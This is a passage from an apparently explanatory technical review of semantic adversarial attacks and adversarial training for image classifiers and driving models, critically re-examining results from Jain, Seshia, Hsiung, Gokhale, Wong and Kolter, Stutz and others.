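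These overall figures average over large differences between classes. Under each of the three attacks, VGG16 recognised no buses but at least 83% of airplanes. Cars made up 42% of the test images, so they dominate the average.

In a survey by Jain and colleagues, 30 people viewed 15 images each. They named 98% of the objects correctly and rated the realism of the changes 6.35 out of 10 on average.

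The team retrained each network for another 20 epochs, or passes through the training set, after replacing a random half of the training images with their altered versions. They tested the retrained networks on test images altered by attacks on the original network and, in a harder test, on images from a new attack that used the retrained network's own gradients. The table shows each network's accuracy on the kind of attack used to retrain it.

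| Network and attack | Before retraining | After retraining, old attack images | After retraining, fresh attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, semantic iterative FGSM | 52.9% | 93.6% | 79.7% |
| VGG16, semantic GD | 65.7% | 94.6% | 91.0% |
| VGG16, semantic CW | 48.5% | 95.0% | 87.9% |
| ResNet-50, semantic iterative FGSM | 46.9% | 94.6% | 50.0% |
| ResNet-50, semantic GD | 61.2% | 94.7% | 56.9% |
| ResNet-50, semantic CW | 69.8% | 95.5% | 71.1% |

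The VGG16 retrained on semantic iterative FGSM misclassified 6.4% of the old attack images and 20.3% of the fresh ones. As with pixel perturbations, testing on reused images makes the defence look stronger than it is. The retrained network's 79.7% accuracy on fresh attack images was still far better than the 53% to 55% it scored without retraining (the higher figure comes from the smaller test set used for fresh attacks). Retraining on one attack also helped against fresh versions of the other two. The network trained on semantic CW did best overall, with at least 87.9% accuracy against every fresh attack and no loss of clean accuracy in that test.

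The fresh attacks used only 232 test images, so each accuracy is uncertain by up to about six points either way. This uncertainty is too small to explain the difference between 93.6% and 79.7%, but it makes the ranking of the three retrained networks unreliable.

Retraining seemed to work as well on ResNet-50 as on VGG16 when the team reused old attack images, but under fresh attacks ResNet-50's accuracy stayed within five points of its value before retraining. A ResNet-50 retrained on semantic iterative FGSM scored 33.1% against fresh semantic GD, well below the original network's 61.2% against that attack. Jain and colleagues nevertheless state that retraining on one method gave some robustness against all of them. In their ResNet-50 table, the row for the original network is identical to the one for VGG16, which looks like a copying error and makes the networks seem easier to compare than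 they are. The figures above for accuracy before retraining come from another of their tables, which covers the full test set.

The attacks on ResNet-50 also changed the camera angle in steps three times as large as the attacks on VGG16 did, and the human survey covered only images made with VGG16. Some of the new ResNet-50 images may therefore show objects from angles that people would also struggle with. Either way, the evidence that this retraining gives robustness to new attacks comes from one network.

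Jain and colleagues also retrained SqueezeDet on street scenes in which they had moved, turned and reshaped the cars. Its mean average precision, a measure of detection quality, rose from 65.9 to 72.8 on altered scenes but fell from 99.4 to 84.7 on unaltered ones. The loss, which they describe as "only" 15 points, is about twice the gain.

None of these tests shows whether a network correctly classifies new objects of a familiar class. *Strike (with) a Pose* (2018) tested this by retraining AlexNet, an older image network, on misclassified poses of rendered objects and evaluating it on seven objects kept out of training. For unseen objects, the paper suggests training on many more three-dimensional models, which are costly to collect.

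### Sampling as a source of training images

Halton sampling over a wide range of angles had produced harder images than any of the gradient attacks on VGG16, but it needed five trials per image. To estimate how useful such images are for training, Jain and colleagues grouped them by the label the network gave them and calculated how mixed the true labels in each group were, giving less weight to images that looked very different from the originals. A high score means the network confuses many classes. The wide-range Halton images scored 1.12, the semantic CW images 0.95 and the unaltered images 0.12.

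This score measures how badly the current network does and may not predict what a network would learn from the sampled images. Jain and colleagues don't report the accuracy of a network retrained on those images, so their experiment doesn't establish that gradient attacks produce better training data.

In their detection experiment, Dreossi and colleagues compared samplers after retraining, and Halton sampling gave slightly better results than uniform sampling. It also took 92 seconds to find each counterexample, compared with 30 seconds for uniform sampling. This is hard to reconcile with their other finding, that Halton sampling produces nearly three times as many counterexamples in the same number of tries. It is therefore unclear how much extra time it takes to find more varied training images.

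### A braking system that still crashed

A better classifier does not necessarily make a safer machine. Seshia and colleagues tested this with a simulated car that braked whenever its network detected a cow on the road. They trained a small network on 1,000 road images to label camera pictures as "cow" or "not cow", and it reached 95% accuracy. They then searched over the cow's orientation, sideways position and colour, and found arrangements in which the car hit the cow.

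The team added the test images that the network had misclassified to its training set and trained for 20 epochs, once with the usual loss and once with the hinge loss. Both retrained networks reached about 92% accuracy on the validation images. When either one controlled the brakes, the car still hit the cow in an adversarial arrangement, but at a lower speed, because the network detected the cow earlier and the car started braking sooner.

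Validation accuracy averages over many scenes, whereas a collision depends on a run of images in one scene. The retraining images may also have been a poor match for the problem, because the team selected them for being mislabelled, not for leading to a crash. There were probably few of them, since 95% accuracy leaves only about ten errors if the test set was the fifth of the images that the team had held out.

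Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) had more success in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*. They used VerifAI to test an experimental Boeing system that uses a neural network to keep an aircraft on the centreline of a runway, and found conditions in which the aircraft strayed far from the line or left the runway. They sorted these failures into distinct cases and confirmed the cause of each with further tests before retraining the network. Retraining eliminated several of the failure cases and improved the system's overall performance. Diagnosing the failures first may explain the better result, although the two systems differ in too many ways to be sure.

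### The hinge-loss experiment

Seshia and colleagues also tried to reduce confident mistakes by changing the loss. For an image with correct label $l$, where $\hat{y}_i$ is the network's confidence in label $i$, the hinge loss is

$$\ell(\hat{y}) = \max\big(0,\; k + \max_{i \neq l} \hat{y}_i - \hat{y}_l\big)$$

When $k$ is negative, the loss is zero for narrow mistakes. With $k = -0.1$, a network that gives a picture of a cow 46% for "cow" and 54% for "not cow" has a loss of zero, because the wrong label leads by less than 0.1. The team trained the cow network with five values of $k$ and tested each version on the original test set and on counterexamples to the network trained with the usual loss. Log-loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network assigns to the correct label.

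| $k$ | Accuracy, counterexamples | Accuracy, original test set | Log-loss, counterexamples | Log-loss, original test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 69% | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| −0.01 | 0% | 77% | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| −0.05 | 67% | 52% | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| −0.1 | 89% | 50% | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| −0.25 | 77% | 51% | 0.68 | 0.70 |

They conclude that penalising confident mistakes improves accuracy on counterexamples but lowers it on the original test set. Accuracy on the counterexamples rose from 11% to 89%, but accuracy on the original test set fell to 50%, which is chance level on a balanced task with two labels.

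The networks typically gave both labels a probability near one half, which explains what happened. A network that does so exactly for every picture has a log-loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$, and every log-loss in the table lies between 0.68 and 0.70. Even where the network got 89% of the counterexamples right, it typically gave the correct label a probability of only about 51%. When both confidences are 0.5, the training loss is $\max(0, k)$, which is zero for every $k$ in the table. Zero is the lowest possible loss, so training does not push a network away from 50/50 predictions.

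When all outputs are this close to one half, a slight bias towards one label decides the accuracy. For example, if most of the counterexamples were missed cows, a network biased towards "cow" would get most of them right without having learned anything about cows. The set may also have been tiny, since all five accuracies on it are within one percentage point of a multiple of 1/9, as they would be with nine pictures. The experiment is therefore no evidence that this loss makes a classifier more robust. The hinge-loss network in the braking test reached about 92% on validation images, so it must have been trained differently, but the paper does not give its value of $k$.

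### Later work with simulators

Most recent work of this kind uses nearly the same loop to train models that control a car or a robot, rather than classifiers. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests a driving model after each training round and uses an updated map of its failures to choose the next scenes. These scenes are more realistic than pasted cars because the system inserts new traffic into three-dimensional reconstructions of real streets. *RoboCoEvo* (2026) applies a similar loop to robots. It slightly alters observed failures to produce more of the same kind, and keeps the data from all earlier rounds so that the robot does not lose what it has learned.

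*F4R* (2026) nearly makes the comparison missing from the 2018 detection experiment. It trains two robot controllers with the same architecture, settings and amount of simulated practice, one in scenes varied around its diagnosed failures and the other in scenes varied broadly. The paper argues that broad variation may dilute training on the failures that matter and widen the gap between simulation and reality.

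The correct label for a misclassified rendering is already known, but a failed robot action doesn't show what the robot should have done. *VLAMotor* (2026) therefore uses an AI agent to repair each failure found in testing, and trains the robot's model on the repaired version. A related problem is that a new test scenario may be unsolvable. Users of *Fail2Drive* (2026), a driving benchmark, can first run a reference driving program to check that a scenario is solvable, much as a human check confirms that an altered image still has its old label.

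Retraining in a simulator can also teach a model patterns specific to that simulator. *Fail2Drive* adds unfamiliar objects to CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. When the team put a mailbox on the centreline, out of the car's way, a driving model called PlanT 2.0 swerved widely around it, apparently because traffic cones stand in a similar place in one of CARLA's construction scenes. *LaWanle* (2026) leaves CARLA out of its tests because the simulator's few scripted scenes allow a model to overfit. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) notes that most studies provoke failures in driving models without investigating how they arose. Fremont and colleagues did investigate this before retraining.

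Realism has also been hard to combine with gradient search. According to *UNDREAM* (2025), researchers had to choose between differentiable renderers, which cannot simulate complex weather or traffic, and photorealistic simulators, which provide no gradients. The paper offers software that connects the two.

*Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) studies driving models that still fail to brake for hazards they perceive. In 24 reconstructed street scenes, the share of runs with a frontal collision rose from about one in four to about four in five when the team placed a stationary vehicle in the car's path, even though the model could replan as it approached. More training images of stationary vehicles would not necessarily help such a model, because its mistake comes after recognition.

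## Searching for the worst semantic change at every training step

Jain and colleagues computed their attacks once, before retraining, and new attacks could still fool the retrained networks. Adversarial training instead repeats the search for attacks after every weight update. Here, the search covers a few named settings.

### The objective and one training step

Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, trained networks against five semantic changes and a pixel perturbation at once. They call the method generalised adversarial training (GAT). Let $s_k$ be the setting of change $k$, $[a_k, b_k]$ its permitted range, and $o$ the order of the changes. If $T_{s,o}(x)$ is the image after all the changes and $\theta$ again stands for the network's weights, the objective is

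$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{o,\;s_k\in[a_k,b_k]} L\big(\theta,\,T_{s,o}(x),\,y\big)\Big]$$

| Change | Effect of the setting | Permitted range |
|---|---|---|
| Hue | Turns every colour around the colour wheel | −180° to 180° |
| Saturation | Multiplies the colourfulness | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Brightness | Adds to every pixel value, on a scale of 0 to 1 | −0.2 to 0.2 |
| Contrast | Multiplies every pixel value | 0.7 to 1.3 |
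| Rotation | Turns the picture about its centre | −10° to 10° |

The pixel perturbation may move each value by 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and by 4/255 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. One training step works as follows:

1. The program picks one order for the whole batch of images and draws a random starting setting for each change.
2. It applies the first change and computes whether a higher or a lower setting would raise the loss. It then moves the setting in that direction, without leaving the range:

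$$s_k \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[a_k,b_k]}\Big(s_k+\eta_k\,\mathrm{sign}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_k}\Big)$$

3. After seven such moves, it keeps the altered image and applies the next change to it in the same way, until it has used all six.
4. It updates the weights on the final images, with their original labels.

The step size $\eta_k$ is about 18% of the range. If brightness starts at 0.05 and increasing it always raises the loss, it goes to 0.12, then 0.19, and then stops at the limit of 0.2.

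Searching one change at a time fooled an ordinary network more often than adjusting all the settings together, even though a joint search could in principle reach every combination. With the five semantic changes, the step-by-step search fooled the network on 53.6% of the CIFAR-10 images it had classified correctly, compared with 30.9% for the joint search. Hsiung and colleagues think the joint search is harder because it has more variables.

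### Why the order matters

The order of the changes affects the result. For a pixel value of 0.5, a brightness setting of +0.2 and a contrast setting of 1.3, brightening first gives $(0.5+0.2)\times1.3=0.91$, while raising the contrast first gives $0.5\times1.3+0.2=0.85$. The limits of the scale can also erase detail. Brightening by 0.2 turns both 0.85 and 0.95 into 1, the maximum, and no later change of contrast can separate them.

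The attack is also stronger when the pixel perturbation comes last, because the attacker fits it to the already altered picture. If it comes earlier, a later rotation or change of contrast can spoil it. When the change of contrast came before the pixel perturbation, a pixel-trained network failed on 58.2% of the ImageNet images it had classified correctly, compared with 48.8% in the reverse order. For hue, the figures were 72.3% and 64.6%.

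Six changes have 720 possible orders, too many to try for every batch. Hsiung and colleagues therefore use a table with one row per position in the sequence and one column per change, in which every row and column sums to 1. At each position, they blend the results of all six changes, weighted by that row's entries. Blending makes the loss a smooth function of the table, so they can raise the entries that increase the loss and then rescale the rows and columns. Finally, they use the table to assign each change to a position.

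Learning the order of the semantic changes makes the attack stronger. The ordinary ResNet-50 kept 59.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against the five semantic changes in random order, but 44.2% in the learned order. Learning the order during training had a much smaller effect. Networks trained with random orders scored 66.0% against the five semantic changes and 18.8% against all six, while networks trained with learned orders scored 66.6% and 21.8%. Learning the order also raised the training time from 16 hours to 28 on eight GPUs. For ImageNet, Hsiung and colleagues used only random orders.

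### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The table gives the accuracy of three ResNet-50 networks on each dataset. The combined attacks use the learned order. AutoAttack is a standard test made up of four pixel attacks.

| Test | CIFAR-10: ordinary | CIFAR-10: pixel-trained | CIFAR-10: GAT | ImageNet: ordinary | ImageNet: pixel-trained | ImageNet: GAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 95.2% | 87.0% | 82.1% | 76.1% | 62.4% | 60.0% |
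| Hue | 81.8% | 70.8% | 80.6% | 50.9% | 38.1% | 51.0% |
| Saturation | 94.0% | 84.8% | 80.8% | 72.5% | 58.4% | 58.1% |
| Rotation | 88.1% | 79.5% | 78.0% | 68.2% | 51.0% | 56.5% |
| Brightness | 92.1% | 77.0% | 80.4% | 69.2% | 53.6% | 57.7% |
| Contrast | 93.7% | 79.9% | 79.5% | 71.8% | 55.9% | 58.1% |
| Five semantic changes combined | 44.2% | 21.3% | 66.6% | 20.6% | 9.0% | 38.9% |
| Pixel perturbation (AutoAttack) | 0.0% | 49.2% | 41.9% | 0.0% | 28.9% | 20.9% |
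| All six combined | 0.0% | 3.7% | 21.8% | 0.0% | 2.8% | 11.8% |

Hsiung and colleagues conclude that GAT makes a network robust to each individual change and every combination they tested. This is generous for single semantic changes, because the ordinary network was more accurate than the GAT network under all five on CIFAR-10 and under four of the five on ImageNet, where the two tied on hue. In most of these tests, the GAT network misclassified fewer of the images it had classified correctly before the change (the exceptions are saturation and contrast on CIFAR-10), but it had classified fewer correctly to begin with. Someone who expects only one such change at a time, within the tested ranges, would do better with ordinary training.

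GAT helps when changes are combined. If the five changes caused errors independently, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy against each one would imply about 71% accuracy against all five together. Its measured accuracy is 44.2%, so the network classifies many images correctly under each change alone but not under the combination. GAT raises accuracy against the combination to 66.6%, which still leaves a third of the images misclassified.

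Much of that gain needs no search. For comparison, Hsiung and colleagues altered the CIFAR-10 training images once, with random settings in random orders, and then ran ordinary pixel adversarial training on them. This raised a larger network's accuracy against the five combined changes from 8.1% to 47.5%, about two thirds of the improvement from GAT with learned orders, which reached 66.7%.

The single-change figures may also overstate every network's robustness. Each signed step in the test turns the hue by at least 45 degrees, so ten steps can miss a narrow range of colours that fool the network. Hosseini and Poovendran's single random change of hue fooled a different ordinary network on more than 14% of images, while this search over the whole colour wheel fooled ResNet-50 on 14.4%. Testing every degree would take 360 versions of each image and show whether the search misses such colours.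 On ImageNet, the figures could instead understate robustness, because some hue shifts may change the correct label, since lemons and oranges are separate classes.

GAT's 21.8% could fall if someone designs a better search. In an earlier version of the work, *Generalizing Adversarial Training to Composite Semantic Perturbations* (Tsai, Hsiung and colleagues, 2021), a pixel-trained network scored 16.1% against all six changes. A year later, the revised attack cut the score to 3.7% for what appears to be the same network, with the same 87.0% clean accuracy.

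Hsiung and colleagues also ranked the ten leading CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench by accuracy under AutoAttack and under the random-order and learned-order versions of their combined attack. The AutoAttack ranking had correlations of only 0.36 and 0.38 with the other two, which they take as a sign that pixel tests alone are incomplete. But the two combined-attack rankings agreed even less with each other, at 0.16. With ten networks of similar strength, these rankings are probably mostly noise.

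### Attribute-guided adversarial training

GAT needs a formula for each change, but some changes, such as those to an object's shape or material, have none. For these, *Attribute-Guided Adversarial Training for Robustness to Natural Perturbations* (Gokhale, Anirudh and colleagues, 2021) uses a "surrogate function", a differentiable generator that approximates the change. Engineers name the attributes that may vary after deployment, but they don't need images from the new conditions.

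They begin with the usual worst-case objective, over attribute values $\alpha$ within a distance $\epsilon$ of the original. The search they actually run is different. It changes $\alpha$ to minimise

$$\ell_{\text{cls}}-\beta\big(\lambda_1\|z-z^{\text{gen}}\|^2+\lambda_2\|\alpha-\alpha^{\text{gen}}\|^2\big)$$

where $\ell_{\text{cls}}$ is the classification loss on the generated image, $z$ and $z^{\text{gen}}$ are the network's internal features for the original and generated images, and $\beta$, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are fixed weights. The search thus looks for images that are far from the original but that the classifier still labels correctly. The classification term is there to preserve the label, yet it also steers the search away from the images that fool the network. The method is closer to augmentation with unusual examples than to adversarial training in the strict sense.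 It also searches only every few epochs and adds the new images to the training set, where they stay.

Gokhale and colleagues tested attribute-guided training in three settings. In the first, a network had to name the colour of a single rendered object, which appeared in the upper half of the scene in the training pictures and in the lower half in the test pictures. Accuracy was 59.9% with ordinary training, 65.5% with the better of two pixel-based augmentation methods, and 69.5% with attribute-guided training, which used AttGAN to alter the objects. Setting $\beta$ too high made AttGAN produce scenes with several objects of different colours, which no longer had one correct label.

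The second test used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and altered the test images by random rotations, shifts and changes of scale. Accuracy with all three alterations combined rose from 21.9% to 41.4%. Nearly all of this gain came from shifts, where accuracy rose from 27.7% to 53.0%, while accuracy on rotated digits barely changed, from 84.4% to 84.9%. The generator was an exact geometric formula, so the obvious comparison is training on random rotations and shifts from the same formula. The paper doesn't report this comparison, so it is unclear what the search adds.

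The third test used CIFAR-10-C, which adds fog, blur, noise and other corruptions to CIFAR-10 images. Average accuracy at the highest severity rose from 66.4% to 72.3%, while clean accuracy fell from 90.6% to 89.3%. All three tests measure generalisation to new conditions. None of them searches for the worst case, so they don't measure how the networks would fare against an attacker.

### Perturbation sets learned from data

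Some changes, such as a new light in a room, have neither a formula nor a list of attributes, but people can photograph a scene before and after. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, train a generator $g$ on such pairs. It takes an image $x$ and a short vector $z$ and returns an altered image. The set of allowed changes is then

$$S(x)=\{g(z,x):\|z\|\le\epsilon\}$$

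Adversarial training then searches over $z$, whose entries have no names.

A learned set is useful only if it contains the real changes. Wong and Kolter require that, for each real pair, some $z$ within the limit closely reproduces the altered image. They also require that real alterations are likely under random draws of $z$, which makes the set suitable for augmentation. Their generator is a conditional variational autoencoder, a network that compresses the difference between two images into $z$ and rebuilds the altered image from $z$. They prove that a sufficiently well-trained generator has both properties, with error bounds that depend on how well it fits the data.

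One generator was trained on 12 kinds of CIFAR-10 corruption at the highest severity, and three other kinds were kept for testing. The worst-case columns give accuracy after a search within each of two limits on $z$, one containing half of the encoded corruptions and the other three quarters.

| Training | Clean | Corruptions used in training | Three new corruptions | Worst case, $\epsilon=3.9$ | Worst case, $\epsilon=10.2$ |
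|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 67.0% | 68.1% | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| On the corrupted images themselves | 90.6% | 87.7% | 85.0% | 37.2% | 17.8% |
| On random samples from the generator | 94.5% | 90.5% | 89.6% | 63.3% | 43.4% |
| Adversarial, within the learned set | 94.6% | 90.3% | 89.9% | 66.1% | 55.6% |
| Against pixel perturbations ($\ell_\infty$) | 89.7% | 71.2% | 80.3% | 50.7% | 23.6% |

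Wong and Kolter compare the 66% with 17.8% for training on the corrupted images, but the 17.8% is for the larger limit. The figure for the same limit as the 66% is 37.2%. At this smaller limit the generator matters more than the search, since training on random samples from the generator comes within three points of adversarial training. At the larger limit the search adds 12 points. Random sampling and adversarial training both use the same generator as the attack, which favours them in the comparison with the other methods.

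Wong and Kolter also trained networks to label materials in photographs of about a thousand scenes, each under 25 kinds of lighting. Plain training on all the real lighting conditions gave the best average accuracy, 45.2%, compared with 41.7% for adversarial training with the generator. Under the strongest lighting attack, adversarial training was more accurate, at 35.4% compared with 27.1% for plain training.

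### What carries over from one kind of change to another

Pixel training made networks more vulnerable to combined colour, light and rotation changes. It cut accuracy under these changes from 44.2% to 21.3% on CIFAR-10, from 20.6% to 9.0% on ImageNet, and from 68.7% to 34.7% for another architecture on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The share of correctly classified CIFAR-10 images that the attack could make the network misclassify also rose, from 53.6% to 75.5%, so lower accuracy on unaltered images doesn't explain the increased vulnerability.

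Pixel training helps against blur and noise. Gokhale and colleagues report results for a network trained with adversarial logit pairing, a form of pixel training that also pushes the network to give an image and its altered copy similar scores. Compared with ordinary training, its accuracy was 30 points higher on noise and 6 points higher on blur, but 10 points lower on fog, snow and frost. In Wong and Kolter's table, pixel training also improves accuracy on a mixture of blur, weather and digital corruptions. Pixel training plausibly helps with noise and blur because they alter fine detail, which it teaches a network to rely on less, whereas fog or a change of brightness shifts whole regions by far more than the pixel limit.

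Robustness does not reliably carry over even from one measure of pixel change to another. *ADBM* (2024) tests networks trained against $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, some with about 50 million generated images, and finds limited robustness to perturbations bounded by other norms. *Adversarial Robustness Across Representation Spaces* (Awasthi, Yu and colleagues, 2021) also observes that robustness often holds only for the attack used in training.

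The evidence that semantic training improves robustness to pixel perturbations is weak. GAT networks start from a pixel-trained network and keep the pixel perturbation in training, so their 41.9% under AutoAttack doesn't come from semantic changes. Adding those changes lowered pixel robustness by 7 points on CIFAR-10 and 8 on ImageNet. *Natural Perturbed Training for General Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2021) reports that training on natural perturbations beat pixel adversarial training even on adversarial images. This is hard to reconcile with the 0.0% that ordinary networks score under pixel attacks, unless the attacks were weak or reused. Gokhale and colleagues make a similar claim, but their tables include only random noise, on which their method scored 65.8% and adversarial logit pairing scored 75.4%.

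Training on one semantic change helps with another when the two are alike. Gokhale and colleagues' network, trained with blur as the only change, gained 8 points on weather and 6 on blur, but only 4 on noise. Wong and Kolter's network did as well on three new corruptions as on the 12 it had trained on, but the new ones were one each of weather, blur and digital damage, the categories used in training. Hsiung and colleagues never leave any of their changes out of training, so their results can't show whether training on hue and contrast, for example, protects against rotation.

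### Costs and later evaluations

The pixel perturbation causes most of GAT's loss in clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy drops from 95.2% to 87.0% with pixel training and then to 82.1% with GAT. On ImageNet, the same steps lower it by 13.7 and 2.4 points. On SVHN, the GAT network reached 93.6%, compared with 90.3% for the pixel-trained one. When training included no pixel attack, clean accuracy fell by 0.6 points in Wong and Kolter's work and by 1.3 in Gokhale and colleagues'.

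GAT requires a lot of computation. With seven search steps for each of six changes, it computes at least 42 gradients per batch before updating the weights, compared with seven for a pixel perturbation alone. Training ResNet-50 on ImageNet took about three days on 64 GPUs, or some 4,600 GPU-hours. Training the starting network on pixel perturbations takes additional computation, and Hsiung and colleagues found training from scratch unstable.

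The largest gap in these evaluations is the lack of tests on unforeseen attacks, which search for the worst case among changes absent from training. Daniel Kang and colleagues proposed such tests in 2019, including adversarial fog and snow. Hsiung and colleagues cite the proposal but attack GAT only with the six kinds of change used in its training. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) uses much wider ranges than Hsiung and colleagues do, with saturation between 0.1 and 1.9 times the original. But it draws the settings at random, so a network could do well on its tests and still fail against a worst-case search.

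*StyleAT* (2026) keeps both kinds of training, fine-tuning face recognition networks for accuracy on unaltered faces, robustness to semantic edits, and robustness to pixel perturbations. It includes pixel perturbations because some semantic attacks were found to add imperceptible pixel changes to their edits, a suspicion also raised by *SemanticAdv*'s 100% success rate. The training applies the pixel attack after the semantic attack, the order that did more damage in Hsiung and colleagues' tests. Adding the pixel attack did not reduce robustness to the method's own semantic edits, so pixel training need not weaken a network against semantic changes if the training includes those changes too.

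## Training on worst cases that stay close to real data

Hsiung and colleagues searched over changes they had chosen by hand. With a generative model, an attacker can search more broadly, changing anything as long as the result still looks like real data. Several teams have argued that training on such images should raise clean accuracy, which adversarial training usually lowers. Many of the changes found this way are hard to name because most of the numbers that control a generative model have no labels, so only part of this work concerns semantic changes in the strict sense.

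### The data manifold

An image whose pixels are all set at random looks like static. Real images occupy only a small part of pixel space, and researchers call this part the data manifold. A manifold is a smooth surface inside a space with more dimensions, like a curved sheet of paper in a room.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, built a dataset called FONTS for which they knew this surface exactly. A program made each picture by taking a letter from A to J in one of 1,000 fonts and shifting, slanting, scaling and rotating it. Each picture has 784 pixels, but for a given letter and font, six numbers determine all of them. Nobody knows the surface for real photographs, so researchers approximate it with the set of images a generative model can produce.

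Their argument for training on this surface has four steps:

1. Ordinary pixel attacks move an image off the manifold. Training on the results forces a network to learn noise patterns that never occur in real images, in addition to its actual task, and this lowers clean accuracy.
2. A search that stays on the manifold can also find images that fool the network.
3. Such an image could turn up in a test set, so the network's mistake on it is an ordinary generalisation error.
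4. Training on these images should therefore raise clean accuracy.

The first step has a simple mathematical motivation. Suppose a well-trained network has almost the same low loss everywhere on the manifold near an image $x$. If $v$ is a direction along the surface, moving in that direction leaves the loss unchanged, so

$$\nabla_x L \cdot v = 0$$

If the loss is constant along the data manifold, its gradient is perpendicular to the manifold, and an attack that follows the gradient leaves the manifold. The loss can only be approximately constant, because if it were exactly constant, there would be no on-manifold errors nearby.

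To test this step, Stutz and colleagues attacked FONTS pictures and searched for the point on the manifold closest to each attacked picture. That point was almost always the original picture, so the attack had moved nearly at right angles to the manifold. However, in a space of 784 dimensions, a random perturbation would also be nearly at right angles to a six-dimensional manifold. The result confirms that pixel attacks leave the manifold, but not that they work because they leave it.

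### Where the argument can fail

The fourth step doesn't follow from the third. Clean accuracy is an average over likely images, but the search selects hard images even if they are unlikely. A network could spend much of its training on rare cases and do no better on common ones. Whether worst-case training improves clean accuracy therefore has to be tested.

The generator must also approximate the manifold well. If its images are blurred or distorted, the network learns from images that no camera would produce, which the method was meant to avoid.

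Finally, the correct label must be the same throughout the region searched. The manifold contains every class, so an attacker who moves far enough along it can turn an image of a 5 into an image of a 6. Stutz and colleagues therefore count an image as an on-manifold adversarial example only if its original label is still the most probable under the true data distribution.

Stutz and colleagues used this condition to criticise an argument by Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues that, on certain data, no network can be both robust and accurate. In a simple version of that argument, the labels are +1 and −1, and each input has two coordinates. The first equals the label 90% of the time, and the second is spread around +3 for one label and −3 for the other. The attacker may move the second coordinate by 6, which puts a typical input of one class in the middle of the other. A network that then changes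 its answer is correct, but the proof counts the new answer as an error. Stutz and colleagues acknowledge that other definitions of robustness may lead to other conclusions.

### Known and learned manifolds

For real datasets, Stutz and colleagues trained a generator called a VAE-GAN. Like a Fader Network, it has an encoder and a decoder, and the numbers that pass between them form the latent code $z$. A further network learns to tell the decoder's pictures from real ones, which pushes the decoder towards realistic output. To protect the labels, they trained a separate generator for each class. The attack then searches for a small change $\zeta$ to the code:

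$$\max_{\|\zeta\|_\infty \le \eta} L\big(\theta,\, \mathrm{dec}(z+\zeta),\, y\big)$$

One such attack removed the tail of a handwritten 8. Another removed the collar of a pullover in Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes.

They trained classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 images, half of them unaltered and half altered by this attack. They plot the results as curves without giving exact figures. On FONTS, where the manifold is known, the training clearly improved accuracy on unaltered images, especially when there were few training images. Using a learned generator instead kept most of this gain on FONTS. The gain was still significant on handwritten digits but smaller on Fashion-MNIST and on photographs of faces, where many of the generated pictures looked unrealistic.

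They also searched over shifts, slants, scales and rotations of the original image, without a generator. This restored the gain on both the digits and the clothes, and worked better than sampling the same transformations at random. So when the changes that preserve a label are already known, a list of them can be more useful than a learned manifold.

A further test confirmed that the labels matter. When one generator covered all classes, attacks crossed class boundaries even after the team cut the permitted change from 0.3 to 0.1. Training on these attacks gave slightly lower clean accuracy than ordinary training.

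### Mixing the features of different images

Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations*, protect the label by dividing the latent code into two parts. The part $z_\parallel$ determines the label, and the part $z_\perp$ has no bearing on it:

$$P(y \mid z_\parallel, z_\perp) = P(y \mid z_\parallel)$$

The attacker may replace $z_\perp$ with any other permitted value but must leave $z_\parallel$ unchanged. The method, AdvMix, starts from a random replacement, follows the gradient to raise the classifier's loss, and trains the classifier on the resulting image with its original label.

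The generator is StyleGAN, which builds a picture in layers from coarse to fine, each with its own "style" settings. In faces, the coarse styles control features such as pose, and the fine styles mainly control colour. AdvMix keeps one face's coarse styles and replaces its fine styles with those of another face. A smiling face might gain make-up or a different skin tone, but it should still smile.

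This can break a misleading association in the training data. If most of the smiling people in a dataset wear make-up, a classifier may learn to use make-up as evidence of a smile. Mixing produces smiling faces without make-up. Gowal and colleagues report that AdvMix reduced a smile detector's error rate by 21% in relative terms, which would lower an error rate of 10% to 7.9%.

The division depends on the task, since styles that are irrelevant to detecting a smile would determine the label when detecting make-up. Gowal and colleagues acknowledge that a clean division is rarely available, because people often don't know which variations should affect a label.

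Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training*, use the same generator with fewer restrictions. They change coarse and fine styles, as well as the "noise" inputs that StyleGAN uses for small details. Their attack starts from a newly generated picture and moves the settings towards the class to which the classifier assigns the lowest probability. Only pictures that the classifier mislabels within ten steps enter the training set. On LSUN, a collection of scenes and objects, each step moves a style setting by 0.004, so ten steps move it by at most 0.04. This cap acts as a norm limit, although Poursaeed and colleagues call their examples unrestricted.

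They criticise AdvMix for avoiding coarse changes, which they say do not alter a label such as gender. Their evidence is good but covers other labels. People judged 4,800 of their altered pictures of scenes, cars and cats, and the majority label matched the intended one for 98.7% of the style changes and 99.7% of the noise changes. The check included no faces, and a coarse change to a face might well affect whether people see a man or a woman.

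### Generators that reproduce an image exactly

A VAE-GAN loses detail when it encodes and rebuilds an image, even if nobody changes the code. Yüksel, Stich and colleagues (2021), in *Semantic Perturbations with Normalizing Flows for Improved Generalization*, suspected that this loss explained the poor results on harder datasets. They replaced the VAE-GAN with a normalizing flow, a generator built entirely from reversible steps. A typical step splits its input into two parts, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and computes

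$$y_1 = x_1, \qquad y_2 = x_2 \odot e^{s(x_1)} + t(x_1)$$

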